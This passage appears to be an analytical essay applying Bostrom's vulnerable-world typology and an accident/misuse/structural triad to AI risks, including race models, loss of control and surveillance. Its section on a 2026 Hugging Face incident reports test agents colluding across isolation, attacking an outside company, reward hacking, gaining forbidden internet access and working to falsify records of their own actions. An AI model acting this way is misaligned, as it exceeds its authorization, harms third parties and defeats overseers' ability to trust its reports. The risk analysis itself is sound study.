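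Some of the actors are powerful. Large companies and governments would make some of the most important decisions, and a government that held back alone might fall behind its rivals. Gradual disempowerment is therefore best described as similar to Type-2b, though it usually falls below the threshold and also includes some of the pressures of Type-2a. It fits the triad much more easily, as a structural risk, because one person's refusal to use AI would change almost nothing and no one needs to intend the result.

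### AI as an accelerator of invention

People can use AI for a particular purpose, such as making a weapon or saving on wages, but AI that can do scientific research could also speed up invention of every kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is more likely than not that a century's worth of technological progress will happen within ten years of AI matching human researchers.

They use a standard economic model in which the growth rate of technology is

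α × S^λ × A^(−β),

where S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, and β at 2.4, because new ideas become harder to find. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, as it roughly has, technology grows steadily by 0.75 × 4/2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year.

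To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, and then grow by 40 per cent a year, for a total increase of about 620 times over ten years. One conservative projection is that AI would increase total research effort about ten million times in the decade after it matches human researchers.

Science needs experiments as well as thought, which could limit how much AI speeds it up. Drug trials take time, and some experiments cannot begin until others have finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also expect fast progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science to make up for slow progress elsewhere.

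A version of the objection that they credit to Phil Trammell is harder to answer. If progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because the remaining work has to happen in sequence, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times faster. That calculation ignores the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and they concede that their case "no longer seems clear" once this is included. A century of progress in a decade is a serious possibility, but it depends on how far thinking can substitute for experiments.

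In terms of Bostrom's urn, AI would let people draw balls faster. Suppose that each year's worth of ordinary progress has a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a black ball. The chance over ten ordinary years is about 5 per cent, but if those ten years contain a century of progress, it is 39 per cent. The risk rises because people reach more inventions before they have had time to change their institutions, even though no single invention has become more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining history since 1925 at ten times its actual speed, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

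Faster research would bring defences sooner too, but people also have to build and install them. Suppose that a dangerous invention appears every 20 years, that discovering a defence takes another ten years and that deploying it takes five. On average, the world faces 15/20, or 0.75, undefended dangers at a time. If invention and discovery speed up tenfold but deployment still takes five years, a new danger appears every two years and stays undefended for six, so the average rises to three. If deployment also sped up tenfold, the average would stay at 0.75. Slow deployment matters for defences such as lamps that disinfect indoor air and stockpiles of protective equipment, which need factories and installers.

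The inventions could belong to any of Bostrom's types. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that enough insect-sized killer drones for everyone on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar. If any small group could build them, the drones would be a Type-1 vulnerability. Missile defences that made a first strike safe would create a Type-2a vulnerability. They also consider nuclear fusion, which emits no carbon dioxide. If it produced half as much power as the sunlight reaching the Earth, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 25°C. This would be a Type-2b vulnerability if billions of people each gained from using a little more of the energy. An accelerated research programme could also run into a Type-0 hazard that scientists working more slowly would have noticed.

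### Nielsen's argument

Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap methods of causing immense destruction that are nearly impossible to govern. He thinks weapons usually come from better understanding, and he expects superintelligent AI to discover phenomena whose rules nobody yet suspects. So a perfectly obedient AI could still lead people to a recipe for ruin, because the danger lies in what it helps them understand. Nielsen also points out that proving an AI system safe helps only if good actors build it.

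Nielsen illustrates how little help a skilled person may need with a story about the American weapons designer Ted Taylor. Taylor told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a crude nuclear bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design. Knowing that a simple method existed was enough for him to find one, though the scarcity of plutonium still protected everyone. Capable AI might let people without Zimmerman's training do the same, and they would not need bad motives. Nielsen admits that, as a scientist, he finds the puzzle of whether such recipes exist very tempting, though he thinks scientists should resist it.

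Well-aligned AI would help if it recognized a recipe for ruin and kept it secret, but full protection would require every sufficiently capable system to do this, including open-weight ones that users have retrained. Secrecy also brings back Szilard's problem in "easy nukes". If an AI system answers almost every chemistry question but refuses a few closely related ones, a curious student can tell from the refusals where to look.

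Perhaps no recipe exists, or nobody will ever find one. Nielsen thinks that many powerful technologies will remain undiscovered however much intelligence people apply, because matter can be arranged in so many ways. He thinks many arguments about AI stem from a basic disagreement over whether the world is friendly or vulnerable. His argument gives a good reason not to treat alignment as sufficient for safety, but how much danger remains depends on unknown facts about nature.

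### Can either scheme classify an accelerator?

Suppose a biologist asks an AI system about a family of proteins, gets a correct and useful answer, and publishes it. Two years later, a man who has never used AI notices that her paper implies an easy way to make a deadly pathogen, and he makes and releases one.

This case does not fit easily into the triad's misuse category. The man's attack certainly misused biology, but Anderljung and Hazell define AI misuse as requiring harmful intent, and the only person who used AI meant well. It was not an AI accident by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition either, because the system behaved as intended. Shah and colleagues might call it a mistake, because the system did not predict where its answer would lead, although it is hard to see what testing would have revealed the problem. The best fit is the group that *Clarifications about structural risk from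 AI* calls "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI". This label is accurate, but it would apply equally to any other disaster that AI had made more likely.

In Bostrom's typology, the pathogen is Type-1 if many people could follow the same method. The typology has no type for the AI system that helped to find it, because each type describes the danger a technology creates once people have it. Bostrom recognizes that some inventions lead to others, and he advises scientists to think carefully before speeding up "enabling technologies" such as machines that make DNA. An AI system that does research would be an enabling technology for nearly every field, so it could lead to technologies of all four types.

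Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use a concept that fits this role better, the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor. Such a factor may not threaten humanity's future directly, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example, since it could push countries to develop or use worse weapons. In 2022 they applied the idea to existing and near-term AI, arguing that it could worsen other dangers without reaching human-level intelligence. They largely set aside how AI might reduce those dangers. AI that speeds up invention would help people find vaccines as well as pathogens, so whether it was a risk factor overall would depend on whether people could use the vaccines or the pathogens first.

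## Advanced AI that acts against its developers' intentions

An AI system could also cause a catastrophe that nobody who built or used it wanted. Misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend, counts as an accident under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition because the system's behavior is unintended. Bostrom puts one version of the danger under Type-2a, alongside nuclear first strikes. These classifications are compatible, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concerns what the system does and Bostrom's concerns why people switch it on. But both schemes treat people as the ones who act, which is harder to justify if an AI system can make plans and conceal them.

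The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from passive loss of control, which resembles gradual disempowerment. Misalignment mainly raises the risk of active loss of control. In early 2025, the evidence on how likely this was remained mixed, and experts disagreed about the likelihood over the next several years. The report added that intense competition might make developers less likely to do enough safety work. Bostrom's classification starts from this problem.

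### The leader's choice

In a note to his discussion of the atomic bomb, Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligence could be a real-world Type-2a vulnerability. In unfavourable circumstances, a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a developer willing to take greater risks. The note is only two sentences long. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

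1. A superintelligent system that its developer launches too early could devastate civilization.
2. Making the system safe takes time, which a rival can use to catch up.
3. Launching first brings a large advantage, or coming second brings a large loss.
4. At least one rival would accept a higher risk than the leader would.
5. Nobody can make all the developers wait.

If all five are true, even a leader with no interest in money or power may launch too early. Suppose its system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster today, and the rival's system, which would launch next month, has a 40 per cent chance. A leader who cared only about avoiding disaster would launch. Everyone would be safer if all developers waited three years and the risk fell to 2 per cent, but the leader cannot make the others wait. Its decision also depends on its opinion of the rival, so two developers who each believe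 the other is reckless will both hurry.

The third and fourth premises are easier to doubt than the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of a race could dominate the losers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. This weakens the argument more for the United States and China than for rival companies in the same country. The fifth premise is weaker for those companies, though, because a government could impose the same rule on all of them.

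Bostrom's coordination test is whether the developers would still have gone ahead if they had been able to coordinate. In the example above they would have waited, so a disaster would be Type-2a. If they had all misread their safety tests and put the risk at one in a billion, they would probably have launched even with coordination, so a disaster would be Type-0. Misalignment can therefore belong to either type, depending on what the developers believed about the risk.

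The test also depends on what waiting would achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe an argument from its supporters that slowing AI development may also slow alignment research, because researchers may need highly capable systems to study and to use as research assistants. If a ten-year delay would cut the risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, a coordinated world would have a strong reason to wait. If it would cut the risk only to 4.9 per cent, such a world might go ahead to gain new medicines and faster growth, or decide never to build the system. Anyone who calls a race to superintelligence Type-2a assumes that delay, or permanent restraint, would be worth more than those benefits.

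Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. A state receives 4 units if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, but both do worse if they both race than if neither does.

They reject this picture because they think haste makes catastrophe more likely even for the probable winner, though they grant that racing may be warranted against an opponent certain to race. One way to represent their view, with invented numbers, is to reduce the value of racing alone to 2 and the value of a mutual race to 1. A state that puts the chance of its rival racing at p then expects 3 − 3p from holding back and 2 − p from racing, so it should hold back if p is below one half.

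The prisoner's dilemma resembles the version of "safe first strike" in which the attacker gains from conquest. The revised game resembles the version driven by fear, in which trust is enough to keep both sides from acting. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, the danger is still Type-2a for governments that distrust each other, but reassurance could remove it.

### A model of speed and safety

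Bostrom cites a mathematical model of the race that he developed with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

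A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is small, even a weak team can win by taking fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. They do this under three different assumptions about information: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows them all. Applying their formulas to two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1 shows how much the choice of assumption matters.

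With no information, each team has an even chance of winning. If one team cut its safety from 100 to 99 per cent, its chance of winning would rise by half a percentage point, a gain worth about half a point. But it would lose about the same amount by adding a 1 per cent risk of disaster to the half of cases it would have won anyway. Neither team gains by cutting safety, so both choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

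If each team knows its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability, so weaker teams have to take more risk. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety at this level of enmity equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, for example, the leader's safety is 0.3, compared with 0.75 if each team had known only its own capability. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the risk rises to 5/12, or about 42 per cent. The table gives this case and three others.

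| Teams | µ | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in the model, because a team that does not know it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has less reason to gamble. Public information is not always worse than private information, however. The third row shows an exception, where both enmity and the importance of capability are low. Reducing enmity always helps, and adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. (If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, more teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.)

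This is not an argument for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams may need to reach an agreement, and they doubt that anyone could control much of what teams know. A safety agreement would also be hard to enforce if nobody could see what the others were doing.

The model supports Bostrom's classification. If both teams in the first case agreed on complete safety, each would expect a payoff of 0.5 before learning its capability. In the race with public information, each expects about 0.29. Both would sign a binding agreement if they could, so the risk in this case comes entirely from the failure to coordinate. But this result follows from the model's assumption that teams can achieve complete safety. The model leaves out hidden flaws, which could cause a disaster even after all teams had taken every precaution they could think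 of.

### Do people and companies behave this way?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put pairs of volunteers in a simplified race. In each round, a participant chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a participant who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

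Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose the unsafe option about as often as those who faced 60 per cent, and their general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. An exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that they tended to follow their opponents' choices instead. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had just made one. Participants who were behind in the race also tended to take more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions.

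These results fit the race model, in which teams respond to one another, but they are exploratory and need repeating. Bostrom's case is so serious because an unsafe choice could endanger everyone. In the experiment, such a choice put only the person who made it at risk, so the experiment did not test how readily people would endanger others. Some participants might have held back out of conscience if other people had been at risk.

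Companies and politicians have given more direct evidence. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and an August essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of slowing geopolitical rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. That is very close to the choice in Bostrom's note, since the company made its caution depend on its lead.

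Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed on its own to having the evaluators. Accepting them probably slows a company much less than holding back while its rivals do not, so this too is what one would expect of a company in a race.

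OpenAI's behaviour counts partly against the Type-2a reading, because the company took precautions without waiting for its rivals to do the same. After its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI, 2026). It also said that it would pace the development of new capabilities when its safeguards needed time to catch up. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

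Bostrom's argument allows for companies to pause sometimes. A developer bears some of the harm its product does, through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, and these consequences were unusually visible after a public break-in. A delay of a few weeks also does much less damage to a developer than giving up the lead for good. The pauses are good evidence that competition does not overwhelm every other motive. They are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if the warning signs were ambiguous and it believed that waiting meant permanent defeat.

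### The Hugging Face incident

The July incident is a useful test of both schemes because the AI agents did something that neither OpenAI nor anyone else had told them to do. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a set of cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of one of several models working on a separate task. To find out what the models could do, it applied weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898.

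METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By OpenAI's count, 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research carried out the investigation on OpenAI's premises.

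The two accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI emphasizes that they were cheating by searching for solutions. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many agents already had the code they needed, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

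Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had no malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee said that the one he studied "wasn't trying to break things". But METR's later findings show that many of the agents had not simply misunderstood their limits. They joined the attack even though they recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions.

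Under the triad, the incident was an accident, because the systems behaved in ways OpenAI had not intended. In Shah and colleagues' finer division, it would be misalignment rather than a mistake, because the agents' reasoning showed that they were exceeding their instructions. It was not misuse, because OpenAI had asked the agents to attack software in a test but not to attack Hugging Face, and nobody outside the company was directing them.

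OpenAI's conduct also contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, one team noticed agents leaving messages and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have recognized the behaviour as unsafe. The missed warnings are an organizational failure, and the triad has no separate category for those. They could count as structural if commercial pressure led the company to restart its tests too soon. That suspicion is reasonable, but the published accounts do not establish it.

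The incident fell far short of Bostrom's threshold, so it belongs to none of his types, and it is unclear which type a much larger version would be. Companies in a well-coordinated industry would still want to test dangerous capabilities, and might even run more tests, which points away from Type-2a. Type-0 requires that the developers gave the technology ordinary scrutiny, and a company that overlooked weeks of warnings may not have done so. The case most resembles that of the careless laboratory with no rivals, which also fits poorly under either type. A repeat would be even harder to classify as Type-0, because developers now know that agents can behave this way.

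These classifications rest on incomplete evidence. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They did not investigate what happened during training or how the company responded. The finding that the agents under investigation knew they were exceeding their task is well supported, but the exact balance of their motives is much less certain.

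### When the AI system is the actor

Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition includes a "recognizably human distribution of motives", and the triad's misuse and accident perspectives also focus on people who could have behaved differently. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents made some of the most important choices, rather than users or engineers. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

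There are at least three ways to adapt the schemes. One could count a misaligned AI system as a member of the apocalyptic residual, give misalignment its own category, or treat the system as a hazard, like a store of explosives, that does harm only when something sets it off.

#### A member of the apocalyptic residual

The comparison with dangerous people has some support in recent research. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) borrows from criminology the idea that harmful behaviour requires a motive, the ability to act on it and a lack of effective control. In AI systems, these correspond to misaligned goals, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. The three conditions closely match the willing attackers, easy technology and weak policing of a Type-1 vulnerability.

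The comparison with the apocalyptic residual is weakest on motive. The agents in July were pursuing a test score, and a more powerful system might cause a disaster in pursuit of a similarly mundane goal. Unlike members of the residual, it might also lose nothing by causing harm, if doing so gained it resources or kept it from being switched off. In this respect it would be more like the state that attacks for farmland than the man who destroys a city out of hatred.

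Among billions of people with varied motives, some will practically always belong to the residual, but copies of an AI model tend to share the same flaws. Suppose there are 100 models with a million copies each, and each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of having destructive goals. On average a million copies would be dangerous, but there is a 37 per cent chance that none would be (0.99^100). Careful developers could therefore keep this residual empty, which no government could hope to do with the human one. But if even one model had destructive goals, a million capable attackers would appear at once.

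That example may be too simple because it treats a model's goals as fixed. OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another's messages, and some stopped working on their own tasks to help the group. Whether a copy is dangerous may therefore depend on which other copies it exchanges messages with.

#### A category of its own

A separate category would avoid putting AI systems in a role meant for humans. Shah and colleagues already have a category for misalignment, and Hendrycks and colleagues classify the cause of rogue AI as "internal". Bostrom's typology could have a fifth type for a technology that by default devastates civilization because it pursues goals its makers did not intend.

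A new type would be easy to understand and would clearly cover the Hugging Face agents, at least if their actions had been far more destructive. But it would group together cases in which the technology was in use for different reasons. A company might launch a misaligned system because it feared a rival, because its tests had missed the problem, or because a fanatic in charge wanted the system to take over. Bostrom's existing types separate these cases, as Type-2a, Type-0 and something close to Type-1. The distinction matters because a treaty might prevent the first case but would do nothing about the second.

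A new category works better in the triad than in Bostrom's typology because the triad's perspectives already overlap. An analyst can describe the same disaster both as misalignment and as the result of a race between developers. Bostrom prefers to give each case a single type, so he would have to decide whether the system's goals or the developers' incentives mattered more.

#### A hazard that needs a trigger

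In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish a "state of vulnerability" from the catalyst that triggers a loss of control. In a state of vulnerability, an advanced AI system has enough capability and access to cause a loss of control, or could get that access by itself. The catalyst can be either misalignment or a "pure malfunction", such as a software fault unrelated to the system's goals. They compare the state of vulnerability to a bomb with its wires and explosives in place, and the catalyst to whatever sets it off.

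People can create the condition by giving AI systems wider permissions and more important work. Stix and colleagues expect them to do so because the systems will be useful and because competitors who refuse may fall behind. Bostrom's Type-2a and the structural perspective concern how incentives help to create the condition, while the accident perspective examines how a malfunction then turns it into a disaster.

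Stix and colleagues go further and argue that a state of vulnerability would very probably lead to a loss of control eventually, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction, even if researchers solve alignment. But a chance above zero isn't enough to support that conclusion, which also depends on how the chance changes over time. A 1 per cent chance every year adds up to 63 per cent over a century, whereas one that starts at 1 per cent and halves each year, as engineers learn from minor failures, never adds up to 2 per cent. Rapid changes in AI might keep the yearly chance high, as Stix and colleagues fear, since each new system or use brings new ways to fail, but this has to be shown for the systems in question.

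They also sort outcomes by how severe and lasting they are. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still stop it, though doing so may require enormous sacrifices. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. The Hugging Face incident looks like a deviation. Bostrom's threshold would fall within the bounded category if people could still regain control, so the scale covers both the small harms that interest Zwetsloot and Dafoe and the devastation that interests Bostrom.

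A misaligned AI system might seek out the access it needs to do more damage, whereas a spark does not gather explosives. This is where AI differs most from other hazards and where the comparison with a bomb is least convincing. Stix and colleagues allow for this with a second route to the state of vulnerability, in which the AI system gets around the limits that people have set. The July agents did this on a small scale when they gained internet access that OpenAI had not given them. On this route, the condition and the catalyst are not independent, because the same misalignment helps produce both.

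Even so, treating misalignment as a trigger loses less information than the other two repairs. It can account for both the developers' incentives and the system's behaviour, without assuming that the system is malicious. For systems that can extend their own access, it needs one idea from the comparison with criminals, that the system may work against the people trying to contain it.

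## What each classification recommends and what it overlooks

Someone who classes a misaligned AI system as a Type-2a danger will look for an agreement between its developers, while someone who calls it an accident will probably start with better engineering. Bostrom's types generally lead to changes in how states police their citizens and deal with one another, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe's perspectives lead to changes in a user, an engineer or the situation in which both act.

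### Four routes to stabilization

Bostrom lists four ways the world could, at least in theory, survive a vulnerability. It could restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance.

Bostrom rules out stopping technology altogether. He uses the word "technology" so broadly that nearly all invention would have to end everywhere, and he would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He instead recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything, a defence that arrives before the weapon can prevent harm that a later one cannot. This is no solution, though, if the defence is far harder to develop than the weapon. Delay can also do harm in what he calls,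 in a note, a "bleeding world", one that is already losing a great deal, for instance because people are dying of ageing that better technology might prevent.

Nielsen objects that safety should not depend purely on altruism. Much of the benefit of a protective technology goes to people who did not pay for it, so markets supply too little of it. He thinks Bostrom leaves this problem unsolved. He suggests taxing companies for the harm their technologies do to others, perhaps through an "AI danger tax" similar to a carbon tax. Such a tax could work for steady, measurable damage such as misinformation. It would be much harder to set for a small chance of devastation, and no company could pay for the damage afterwards.

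Changing motives would achieve little against Type-1 vulnerabilities, since Bostrom expects that even halving the apocalyptic residual would barely reduce the risk. It could do more against Type-2a vulnerabilities, where only a few governments need to become more peaceful.

Preventive policing is the main remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities. It is rarely essential for Type-2b, because polluters can pay for their emissions afterwards and a few can avoid paying without ruining the climate. For Type-2a, it may do harm. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that it would make Type-2a vulnerabilities worse without a reliable way to settle international disputes.

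Global governance is the main remedy for Type-2a. In the "safe first strike" scenario, a world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors, or keep its own arsenal to deter cheating. Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" once effective governance exists, but that governance is difficult to create. The Cold War powers had achieved only limited disarmament after decades of effort. He acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, is a more encouraging case.

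Some Type-1 vulnerabilities need both policing and governance. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone. Even if the country refused because its constitution protects privacy, Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates.

The table summarizes these judgements. Bostrom says little about how the four routes apply to Type-0, so most of the last row is an inference.

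| | Restricting technology | Changing motives | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type-1** | Can buy time | Little help | Essential | Needed if some states will not police |
| **Type-2a** | Can buy time | Some help | Little help, possibly harmful | Essential |
| **Type-2b** | Can buy time | Little help | Usually unnecessary | Needed if states leave the effort to others |
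| **Type-0** | Helps only if somebody suspects the hazard | Little help | Little help | Helps once somebody has found the hazard |

Caution is the best remedy for Type-0, but a careful laboratory that discovers a hazard and stops will prevent a disaster only if less careful ones stop too. As with mirror bacteria, the discovery turns a problem of ignorance into one of coordination. Bostrom also doubts that appeals for voluntary restraint do much good when the risk-taker gains profit or prestige and the rest of the world shares the danger.

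### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what extremely effective policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyzes the recording as it arrives and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places where other sensors can watch them. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names unless an investigation needs them. Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers how else a government could use it.

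Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. But the $140 is an illustrative figure, and he doesn't break it down.

The more harm one attacker can do, the better the system would have to work. Suppose again that there are 8,000 willing attackers. If each success kills a million people and police stop nine attackers in ten, 800 million people still die, though this is below Bostrom's threshold for deaths. If one success is enough to cause devastation, police must stop all but about one attempt in 800,000 to keep the total risk under 1 per cent.

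Innocent people would suffer from the system's mistakes. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that means 800,000 innocent prisoners. Keeping the number that low would require a test that wrongly flags only one person in 10,000, which is far better than anyone should expect when only one person in a million is a plotter. He also mentions milder versions, in which only people on a list of suspects wear the tag or the authorities just keep suspects away from dangerous equipment.

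The gravest objection, which Bostrom raises himself, is that the system could make tyranny permanent. A despot could use the system to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to hunt down anybody who lived differently. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such an "architecture of surveillance" would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands.

Governments may not have time to build a surveillance system after a vulnerability appears. Building one takes years, while a blogger might publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow and leave governments hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and a risk even if nobody intends to switch the rest on.

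He replies that engineers might design the system so that several independent parties must agree before it operates, and so that officials see only the information they need. He adds that a careful project started in a calm period might prevent a much worse one started by frightened governments in a crisis. And even if the system did increase the risk of tyranny, he argues, protection from Type-1 vulnerabilities might be worth it.

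The second part depends on how likely a crisis is. Suppose a careful project carries a 5 per cent chance of lasting tyranny and a hurried one 25 per cent, and governments would start the hurried one only if a vulnerability appeared. The careful project then reduces the risk of tyranny only if the chance of a vulnerability is above 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, it doubles the risk from 2.5 to 5 per cent. Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, so he cannot assume that the chance is that high. The careful project might also fail to prevent the hurried one, and he concedes in a note that it could inspire imitators without democratic safeguards.

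The third part has a different weakness. Civilization could recover from an event that killed 15 per cent of humanity, but people might never escape a tyranny that could watch everyone. That would plausibly be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition. Accepting some risk of such a tyranny is easier to justify for preventing extinction than for preventing the lesser devastation that his main hypothesis covers.

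Bostrom concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because they are well known, and he does not judge whether they outweigh the benefits. His argument supports only the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly rejects, so a government could not cite it to justify controlling ordinary political opposition. He suggests starting with biotechnology, for example by tracking key equipment, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff and improving outbreak monitoring. But he holds that only fundamental change could give civilization general protection.

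Nielsen takes the danger seriously but wants to keep most of what liberal institutions provide, including open science. He proposes looking for "provably beneficial surveillance". Most critics of the Panopticon would share that goal, but a proof about a system's design would not stop a government from later replacing the system.

### Changing a user, an engineer or a situation

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's remedies are less drastic than those of the vulnerable world typology. One can reduce misuse by changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, for instance by reviewing AI research before publication, and reduce accidents by making engineers more careful. Reducing structural risk means changing many people's behaviour together through norms and institutions. Those people have to agree on what the problem is and which behaviour is unacceptable, and there must be a way to monitor compliance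 and a credible punishment for violations.

Most of these measures also appear in Bostrom's paper, where he finds nearly all of them inadequate because he asks whether a measure would protect civilization from any black ball. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask instead whether it would reduce a particular harm. Preventing half of all deepfake frauds would be a great success, but civilization would remain nearly as exposed to "moderately easy bio-doom" if a measure stopped only half of the attempts.

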